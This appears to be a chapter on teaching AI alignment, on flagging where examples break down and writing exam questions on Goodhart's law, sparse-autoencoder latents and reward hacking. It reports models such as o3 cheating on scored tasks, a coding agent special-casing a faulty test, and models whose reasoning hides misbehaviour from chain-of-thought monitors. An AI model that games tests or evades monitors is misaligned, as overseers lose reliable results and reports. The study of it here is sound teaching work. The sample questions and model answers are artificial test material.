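The same study examined analogies that 75 doctoral students designed for their own teaching during a course at the University of Zurich. The students used the FAR guide, which divides the work into focus (before class), action (in class) and reflection (afterwards). The guide's designers moved as many steps as they could into the focus phase because even experienced teachers forgot some during live lessons, which is a good reason to write flags in advance.

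The assistants listed 355 similarities and 149 differences, or about five similarities and two differences per analogy. Part of this gap is harmless, since many of the similarities only set up the comparison. But in 32% of the assignments, the assistants gave human intentions to things without minds, such as a fungal protein that tries to steal nutrients unnoticed. Having no mind is an important difference, but they showed awareness of it in only 13 of the 504 similarities and differences.

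That figure makes the oversight look worse than it was, because most of the 504 entries probably had no such problem to notice. The 13 came from 12 assignments, and about 24 assignments had the problem, so up to half of the assistants on those 24 may have noticed it at least once.

Alignment teachers can easily make the same omission. One illustration of reward hacking is the story of Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails and people began to farm rats. The farmers already wanted money, but a model at the start of training doesn't want reward, so a student who assumes it has the farmers' motive will misunderstand what training does.

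The study covers only plans, and few if any of the assistants had taught with these analogies, so it can't show whether listing more differences would have helped their students. It does suggest why flags are uncommon, since few of the assistants had ever seen a teacher discuss where an analogy breaks down or had considered doing so themselves.

### Evidence that stating limits helps

The evidence for including such a flag is weak. USC reports that formal experiments and classroom use have validated Glynn's model, but results for all six steps together can't show what the fifth adds. Gray and Holyoak cite no experiment for their advice about limits. They describe a study in which high school students learned about cells through a comparison with a factory. The students who did best had a picture, a study guide and explicit instruction in how the parts correspond, but Gray and Holyoak don't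 mention any instruction about where the comparison fails.

The closest thing to a test is a study by Else, Clement and Ramirez (2003), *Should Different Types of Analogies Be Treated Differently in Instruction?* They observed seventh-grade students comparing the body's cells to the kernels on an ear of corn. The only relevant similarity was that both are packed closely together. The book and the teachers told students to look at the arrangement of the kernels and ignore features such as color and hardness. Afterwards, 73% of students drew closely packed cells, up from 52%, but many also listed false similarities, such as "We both have a hard shell."

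So a warning doesn't prevent every error. It may have prevented some, but the study can't show how many because it had no comparison group without the warning.

A lesson on blood vessels in the same study suggests a better kind of warning. Students had compared the vessels to a city's water pipes, but one group then built a model in which large and small vessels alternated. The teachers drew this faulty model beside two others, asked the class to vote, and had students explain what would go wrong with it. Some realized that a small vessel so close to the heart would burst. The share of students who showed large vessels branching into small ones rose from 33% before the lessons to 78% afterwards. Else and colleagues can't separate the effects of the discussion and the analogies, but they credit the discussion with a considerable part of the learning. A flag can likewise describe a tempting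 wrong conclusion and explain why it fails.

### The four parts of a flag

A flag for an alignment example needs four parts:

- what the example shares with the principle
- what differs
- which prediction or repair changes as a result
- when someone last checked it

The FAR guide asks for similarities and differences, but alignment students also need the third part, because knowing about a difference isn't always enough, as the medical students' trouble with household pipes showed. These are possible flags for the five pairings:

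- **A reward hack and Goodhart's law.** Both involve a high score without the result people wanted. But the law applies only if something optimized that score, which a record of cheating can't show, so check the prompt, the training data and the tests before redesigning the reward. (Checked December 2026.)
- **A reward model and human values.** A reward model's scores do reflect what people prefer. But they predict only which of two answers these raters would choose under these instructions, so if the trained model neglects a minority's needs, find out who the raters were and how much the answers matter to them before collecting more of the same comparisons. (Checked December 2026.)
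- **A latent and a feature of the network.** Both can track the same property of a text. But a latent belongs to a second network, so an inactive "deception" latent doesn't show that the model is honest until someone has tested the label on reworded text and changed the model's own activations. (Checked December 2026.)
- **A chain-of-thought monitor and interpretability.** Both can help people find out why a model acted as it did. But the monitor reads only what the model wrote, so a clean chain of thought proves little if the model could have reasoned without writing, and penalizing suspicious text may remove the text and leave the behavior. (Checked December 2026.)
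- **AI feedback and amplification.** Both use AI to help judge AI. But in AI feedback the judge compares two whole answers, so if it can't tell which is better, try splitting the question instead of collecting more labels. (Checked December 2026.)

The flag on reward hacking is an instruction to check the prompt, not a guarantee that a new prompt will work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that on a task where OpenAI's o3 often cheated, telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, o3 cheated in all ten runs on one of METR's tasks. Clearer instructions didn't help there either, but threatening disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. A language model judged these runs, so some of the improvement could be better-hidden cheating.

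The flag on monitoring starts with what monitors can do, because a student who hears only about their limits may dismiss monitoring. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR's classifier scored o3's reasoning on 2,752 past queries. METR then read the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that o3 had been reasoning about reward hacking. But METR received only ten of the remaining cases, too few to show how much the classifier had missed.

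### Flags and names in published work

METR opens its post by using "reward hacking" for any kind of cheating, and explains in a footnote to the term that the model receives no reward on METR's evaluations. This covers both what the cases share and how they differ, and the footnote is in the right place. The post also carries a date.

The footnote doesn't cover how a reader's predictions or repairs should change. It also traces the cheating to rewards in training, but a sound reward could have taught o3 to be persistent, and that persistence could have led it to cheat on METR's tasks. It would help to add, "We therefore can't tell from our transcripts which reward, if any, needs fixing." Readers who skip the footnote will also come across the post's later claim that "reward hacking is an effective strategy to get reward", which is true in training but not in METR's tests.

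Lambert and colleagues put their flag in the name "reward model of preference", with the last two words added to remind readers that the scores predict preferences. But the sentence that introduces this name also shortens it to "reward model", the term nearly everyone uses. Even the full name leaves out whose preferences they are and what instructions the raters followed. The paper's introduction also keeps the old way of speaking when it refers to "the process through which values are actively encoded into the system".

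Interpretability researchers have gone further and renamed a term. *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, an essay from DeepMind's language model interpretability team, objects to using "feature" for both the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and what a network represents. This is confusing at best, and at worst it assumes that the SAE has found what the researchers were looking for. The team therefore calls the units "latents".

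Using "latent" and "feature" for different things lets researchers make claims that would otherwise sound empty. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents with unusually frequent activations play a role in the network's computation and aren't just noise from training. If "feature" were the word for both, the claim would be "dense SAE features are features", which is uninformative.

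The convention has spread unevenly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines a feature as a concept the model actually operates on, and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one. ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers, reportedly insists on a similar distinction. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, a study guide to the program, a feature is a property of the data, and using separate words stops students from silently assuming that every latent matches one. Yet the guide itself later uses "feature" for latents, both in "feature dashboard", the name of the page where students inspect a latent, and in the instruction to find "one feature that looks semantic". A 2025 paper also titled *Position*, which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, uses "feature" for the units and "concept" for the property of the input.

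A student who learns to say "latent" will therefore still see "feature" used in several senses. Using the new word also doesn't prevent mistakes about what a latent detects, because its label can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that picks out Italian concepts almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Choices about timing, order and names

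A teacher can flag an example at once or return to it in a later chapter. One reason to wait is that beginners may not know enough to use the flag. Else and colleagues suspect that students made so many errors with the corn because they knew too little about cells to check their own guesses. Gray and Holyoak also point out that making comparisons takes mental effort, which beginners need for the material itself. But some students will never reach the later chapter, and medical students tended to remember the core of an analogy and forget the corrections. The best compromise is probably to flag the example briefly at once and explain it more fully later.

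Teaching the principle first saves time and gives beginners something to look for. If students see the cases first, they have to work out the principle themselves. Gray and Holyoak cite evidence that structured but challenging attempts at discovery can lead to better learning and transfer than immediate instruction. But alignment students who compare two similar transcripts of cheating may discover the wrong principle, so starting with cases suits students who already know how training works.

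One example is enough to make a principle memorable, but a contrasting pair shows better where it stops applying. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. A student who has seen only the CoastRunners example may think that o3 misunderstood its task.

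A pair of cases takes more class time and is harder to follow. Gray and Holyoak recommend keeping both cases in view and giving students directed prompts, since students who are only asked to compare the cases may miss the right difference. For these two cases, a teacher could ask, "In which case do we know what training rewarded?"

Renaming takes little effort once students know the new word, and it reminds them of the distinction every time they use it. But a name is too short to explain how to fix the problem. Students who learn the term "task gaming", for example, still have to work out that the prompt is worth checking. They also need to know the usual names to read other work. Renaming makes most sense where using the usual name means assuming an answer to the question under study, as calling a latent a "feature" does. In other cases an explanation is more useful.

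### How flags fail

Too many flags make the important one easy to miss. METR's post has ten footnotes, on subjects ranging from the missing reward to which version of o3 produced the numbers. A researcher may want all of them, but a newcomer who reads two or three could easily miss the one about reward. While preparing, a teacher can list every difference and then keep the one most likely to change a student's answer. Which one to keep depends on the lesson. If the teacher compares a cell to a kitchen, the fact that kitchens don't split in two matters before a class on cell division, but hardly at all before a class on how cells make proteins.

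A vague flag doesn't change students' answers. "Goodhart's law is only a rough guide here" is true of most examples in a course, and a student who accepts it may still ask for a better reward model. To test a flag, a teacher can write down the mistake it should prevent, then ask whether a student could believe the flag and still make that mistake.

Flags also go out of date. In June 2025, METR reported that models described their cheating accurately in their reasoning. A flag based on this would now mislead students about GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less when it misbehaves. METR had warned that if blatant cheating disappeared, people would need to check more carefully whether the problem was gone.

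A flag that quotes a rate should name the model and the tasks, because even a recent rate can mislead. On one set of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On another, where it could see the whole scoring function, it cheated more than 43 times as often. The flag on monitoring probably needs checking every few months. The one on reward models should last longer, because it depends much more on what can be learned from comparisons than on any particular model.

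### A misleading paragraph, rewritten

This invented paragraph resembles many short introductions to reward hacking. Its example comes from METR's post.

> Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law. An AI acts to maximize its reward, so if the reward is only a proxy for what we want, the AI will find a loophole. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program, o3 found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it instead. To prevent this, developers need a reward that better captures what we want.

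The second sentence gives every AI a motive that only some models may have, and the introductory textbook's correction would fix it. The example is a harder problem, because it comes from a test that gave o3 no reward, so the repair in the last sentence may have nothing to do with the cause. A rewritten version could use the boat as the main example and keep o3 as a contrast, with a flag:

> Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the game CoastRunners, training rewarded an agent for points, and it learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. A better reward might have prevented this. OpenAI's o3 also got a high score the wrong way when METR asked it to write a fast program: it found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that. But METR's test gave o3 no reward, so Goodhart's law explains the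 cheating only if earlier training rewarded something similar, which the transcript can't show. Before changing a reward, developers should see whether a different prompt reduces the cheating and look for cheats in the training data. (Checked December 2026.)

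## Testing whether students apply a principle too widely

After giving students a flag, a teacher needs to find out whether it changed how they reason. The usual exam question, such as "Explain how this case illustrates Goodhart's law," can't reveal over-generalization, because students can see from the wording which principle applies. They only have to match the case to the law, and a student who applies the law to every failure can do that as well as one who knows its limits.

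For example, a fluent student asked about o3's cheating on METR's task will name a goal, a proxy and a process that optimized the proxy, even though the transcript shows no such process.

Asking students for explanations may even encourage them to apply a principle too widely. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own color, so anyone who memorized the colors could sort all ten. One category also suited cold climates and the other hot ones, but for half the participants, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern. Some participants had to explain why each vehicle belonged in its category, while others said what they were thinking. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly in 15 rounds, compared with 25% of the others. Explaining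 did no harm when the pattern had no exceptions.

Those exceptions were arbitrary, so participants could only memorize them. Exceptions to alignment principles usually have reasons, and a student may discover those reasons by explaining why a case is not an instance of the principle. "Explain whether" is therefore a better opening for a question than "Explain how", as long as the answer is sometimes no.

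### Examples and non-examples

Psychologists who study how people learn concepts use non-examples, which are cases that a learner might wrongly include. In 1972 Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill studied which sets of examples and non-examples lead to correct classification and which lead to particular errors. Tennyson (1973), in *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, continued this work with 260 seventh-graders who were learning to recognize adverbs. Tennyson varied the difficulty of the sentences and how much the examples and non-examples had in common in irrelevant ways, with the aim of producing three errors:

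- over-generalization, in which students accept non-examples
- under-generalization, in which they reject real examples
- misconception, in which they sort by something irrelevant.

The students responded as predicted. Tennyson then removed the non-examples from all six versions of the lesson, and students answered the test at random.

An alignment course could produce the same errors by accident. If every example of Goodhart's law is a game-playing agent, students may conclude that the law applies only to games. If the only non-example is a server crash, they may count every transcript of cheating as an example of the law.

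Micallef and Newton (2022), in *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts*, repeated an earlier experiment and found that people learned better from definitions with examples than from definitions alone. Corral, Carpenter and Clingan-Siverly, in *When being wrong makes you right*, tested non-examples. People judged whether hypothetical studies were true experiments after practice with only true experiments, only flawed ones, or both. They report that practice with flawed studies improved learning.

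*Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* (Williams and Roop, 2025) is the most useful guide to building non-examples. Williams and Roop invented a concept, a triangle with three required features and nine irrelevant ones, and taught it with a video just over two and a half minutes long. The video stated the rule and showed two examples that differed in every irrelevant feature. It then showed three non-examples, each identical to an example except that it lacked one required feature.

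Four students watched the video before any practice. Three of them made at most one error in 72 test questions, and the fourth made four. Another four students practiced first, on up to 216 questions, and learned only whether each answer was right. None learned the concept that way. One mastered the practice questions but then did worse on new ones. All four then watched the video and had perfect scores afterward.

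With only eight participants and no group that saw the rule alone, the study can't show how much the non-examples contributed. The test also didn't measure whether participants could reject every option, because each question showed one example among three non-examples and participants knew that one of the four was right. An alignment student reading a transcript doesn't know in advance whether the principle applies to anything in it.

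Many teachers may not think of using non-examples. In a survey of more than 1,000 people training to teach, described in Deans for Impact's *Putting learning science in practice*, 22% recognized that a task with non-examples was the better one. Students can also apply ideas too widely in subjects other than alignment. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing Conceptual Overgeneralization in Middle School Students’ Reasoning about Quantum Randomness* that learning a new concept brings a risk of extending it too far.

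### Sorting instances from non-instances

This sample question follows Williams and Roop's method as closely as real conditions allow:

> A company wants its support chatbot to solve customers' problems, and measures this by customers' ratings. In past chats, high ratings usually meant that the chatbot had solved the problem. In each case below, ratings then rose while the chatbot solved fewer problems. Is the case an instance of Goodhart's law? Answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and name the fact that decides it.
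>
> 1. The company trained the chatbot on the ratings. It learned to promise refunds that never arrive, and customers rate the chat before they find out.
> 2. The company changed nothing. The customers who wrote in December rated more generously and had harder problems.
> 3. The company trained the chatbot on the ratings. In the same week, the company's order database failed. Once engineers had repaired it, the trained chatbot solved more problems than it had before training.
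> 4. The company did no training. For each message, its software now generates 1,000 replies and sends the one scored highest by a reward model fitted to the ratings. The replies it sends are cheerful and leave out the difficult steps.
> 5. To save money, the company switched to another supplier's chatbot, which promises refunds that never arrive. The supplier hasn't said how it trained the chatbot.

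The model answer is:

| Case | Answer | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Training on the ratings rewarded false promises. |
| 2 | No | Nothing optimized the ratings. |
| 3 | No | The database failure caused the drop, and the training helped. |
| 4 | Yes | Picking the highest-scoring reply optimizes the measure, even though the weights stay the same. |
| 5 | Can't tell | Nobody outside the supplier knows what the training rewarded. |

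The chatbots in cases 1 and 5 behave the same way, so a student who judges only by behavior will say "yes" to both. Case 4 tests for the opposite error, since a student who thinks the law applies only to training will reject it. The teacher should use the six-step check to settle the answers beforehand, and the cases should be new to the class. Otherwise a student can master the familiar questions without learning the concept, as Williams and Roop's participant did.

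### Scoring the answers

Suppose a test has ten cases, of which six are instances of Goodhart's law. A student who answers "Goodhart" every time gets 60%. A very cautious student who accepts only the two most obvious instances also gets 60%:

| Student | Instances accepted | Non-instances wrongly accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Goodhart" every time | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 60% |
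| Accepts only obvious instances | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 60% |
| Checks the conditions and slips twice | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 80% |

The first two students need opposite kinds of help, but their scores don't show this. A teacher needs both rates, because a student can catch every instance by accepting everything and avoid every wrong acceptance by rejecting everything. If the teacher needs one number, a reasonable summary is the rate of instances caught minus the rate of wrong acceptances, which is zero for both strategies.

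The overall score also depends on the mix of cases. If nine of the ten were instances, the first student would get 90% without knowing anything more. The usual exam question includes only instances, so it can't measure the rate of wrong acceptances.

Four non-instances are too few to judge one student. A student who guessed by coin toss would reject all four one time in 16, so if a class of 30 all guessed, about two would look careful by luck. A teacher can add non-instances or combine results from several tests. For cases like the fifth one above, a "yes" should count as a wrong acceptance, because the student has claimed more than the evidence shows.

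### Predicting a result

A prediction question gives two explanations of the same observation and asks where they disagree. This one concerns the latents of a sparse autoencoder:

> A latent labeled "reasoning" is active on worked math solutions and inactive on most web text. It may detect reasoning, or it may detect phrases that are common in worked solutions, such as "Let's break this down". Describe two texts on which these explanations disagree, and say whether each explanation predicts that the latent will be active on each text. Which explanation is more likely?

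A model answer would be:

A shopping list headed "Let's break this down" has the phrase without the reasoning. The latent should be active on it if it detects the phrase and inactive if it detects reasoning. A proof rewritten without such phrases should give the opposite results. If the latent is active on both texts, neither explanation is enough. The latent more likely detects the phrase, because none of the "reasoning" latents that Ma and colleagues closely tested was confirmed to detect reasoning.

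A student who assumes that a latent's label is accurate will often suggest testing the latent on more worked solutions. Both explanations predict activity there, so the test can't distinguish between them. Most of the marks should go to the student's texts and predictions, since a student who only guesses which explanation is more likely will be right half the time.

### Choosing a repair

Repair questions come closest to what students will have to do at work. The figures in this one come from Vaid's experiment, simplified so that the two groups differ in only one sentence:

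> A coding agent has to pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. A sentence in its instructions says that the developers accept any code that passes the visible tests. In 30 of 68 runs, the agent writes special code to satisfy the faulty test. With the same weights but without that sentence, it does so in 4 of 68 runs. The developers must reduce the cheating this week. What should they do first, and why?
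>
> A. Collect more human comparisons and fit a better reward model.
> B. Delete the sentence and correct the faulty test.
> C. Penalize the agent in training whenever its chain of thought mentions special code.

A model answer would be:

> The answer is B. The weights were the same in both groups, so the sentence accounts for most of the cheating, and correcting the test removes the reason for the rest. A may have no effect, because the agent's training reward may have come from tests rather than a reward model. C may teach the agent to stop mentioning the special code while still writing it. The developers should look at the training later, since something in it left the agent ready to cheat.

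A student who treats every reward hack as a case of Goodhart's law is likely to choose A. The question requires a reason because a student guessing at random would be right a third of the time. The last sentence of the answer matters too, because a student who concludes that training is never to blame is still over-generalizing.

### Replicating papers

Students who replicate a paper have to find out what the researchers trained, on which data and with what reward, facts that an exam question would give them. Boaz Barak built Harvard's first AI safety course, in fall 2025, around this kind of work. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* announced that even applicants had to reproduce a variant of a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more widely. The same post raises the question of how to define "reward hacking" precisely.

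*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, describes a midterm assignment for a class of about 70. Students recreated one of five suggested papers and added a small extension, such as a different prompt, model or dataset. The teaching assistant writes that good assignments are hard to do and easy to check, and that recreating a paper's headline figure is a fairly decent way to get both. The extension stopped students from just running a coding agent on the published code.

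The extension is also the part most likely to expose over-generalization, because it tests whether a claim still holds when something changes. The assistant thinks universities could help the field by checking when published results stop holding and how specific their claims are. A teacher could get more from the extension by having students write down beforehand what they predict and what they would conclude if the prediction failed.

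In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), Barak writes that short weekly experiments by student groups went better than expected, and that researchers may find it more useful to hear about failed attempts than to see only the finished product. Barak also worried that students learn less when a course is too philosophical and gives them too little hands-on experience. In an anonymous survey answered by 21 of 69 students, many preferred projects to problem sets. Students also wanted clearer grading criteria, earlier project details and more encouragement to challenge contested claims.

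None of this measures whether students over-generalized less. The format also needs motivated students and a lot of staff time, and the course reimbursed groups up to about $50 per midterm project and $500 per final project. The assistant expected that AI tools might eventually make replications too easy. Coding agents have improved much since then, so a correct figure is now weaker evidence that a student understands the method. A short conversation about the extension, or a sorting question based on the paper, would help test that understanding.

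### Rechecking old questions

New results can make a correct answer wrong. A teacher can guard against this with a simple routine:

1. Beside each question, record the fact that decides the answer, where it came from, which model it concerns and the date.
2. Before each term, look for newer results on that fact.
3. If something has changed, work out the answer again without looking at the old one, and ask a colleague to do the same.
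4. If the new answer differs, either change the answer or add a model and date to the question. If the two people disagree because a term is disputed, such as "feature", put a definition in the question.
5. Correct any flags and other questions that depend on the same fact, and re-mark recent tests if the grades still matter.

For example, a question might describe a leading model that solved a math problem with a nearly empty chain of thought, when a strong competition student would need 20 minutes, and ask whether the model could have worked out the answer without writing down its reasoning. Before GPT-6 Astra, the best answer was "probably not", because problems of that length were well beyond what earlier models could do without visible working, and a good student would have suspected a leaked answer. Such problems are within Astra's range, so a good student should now answer "yes" and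 treat a leak as only one possibility.
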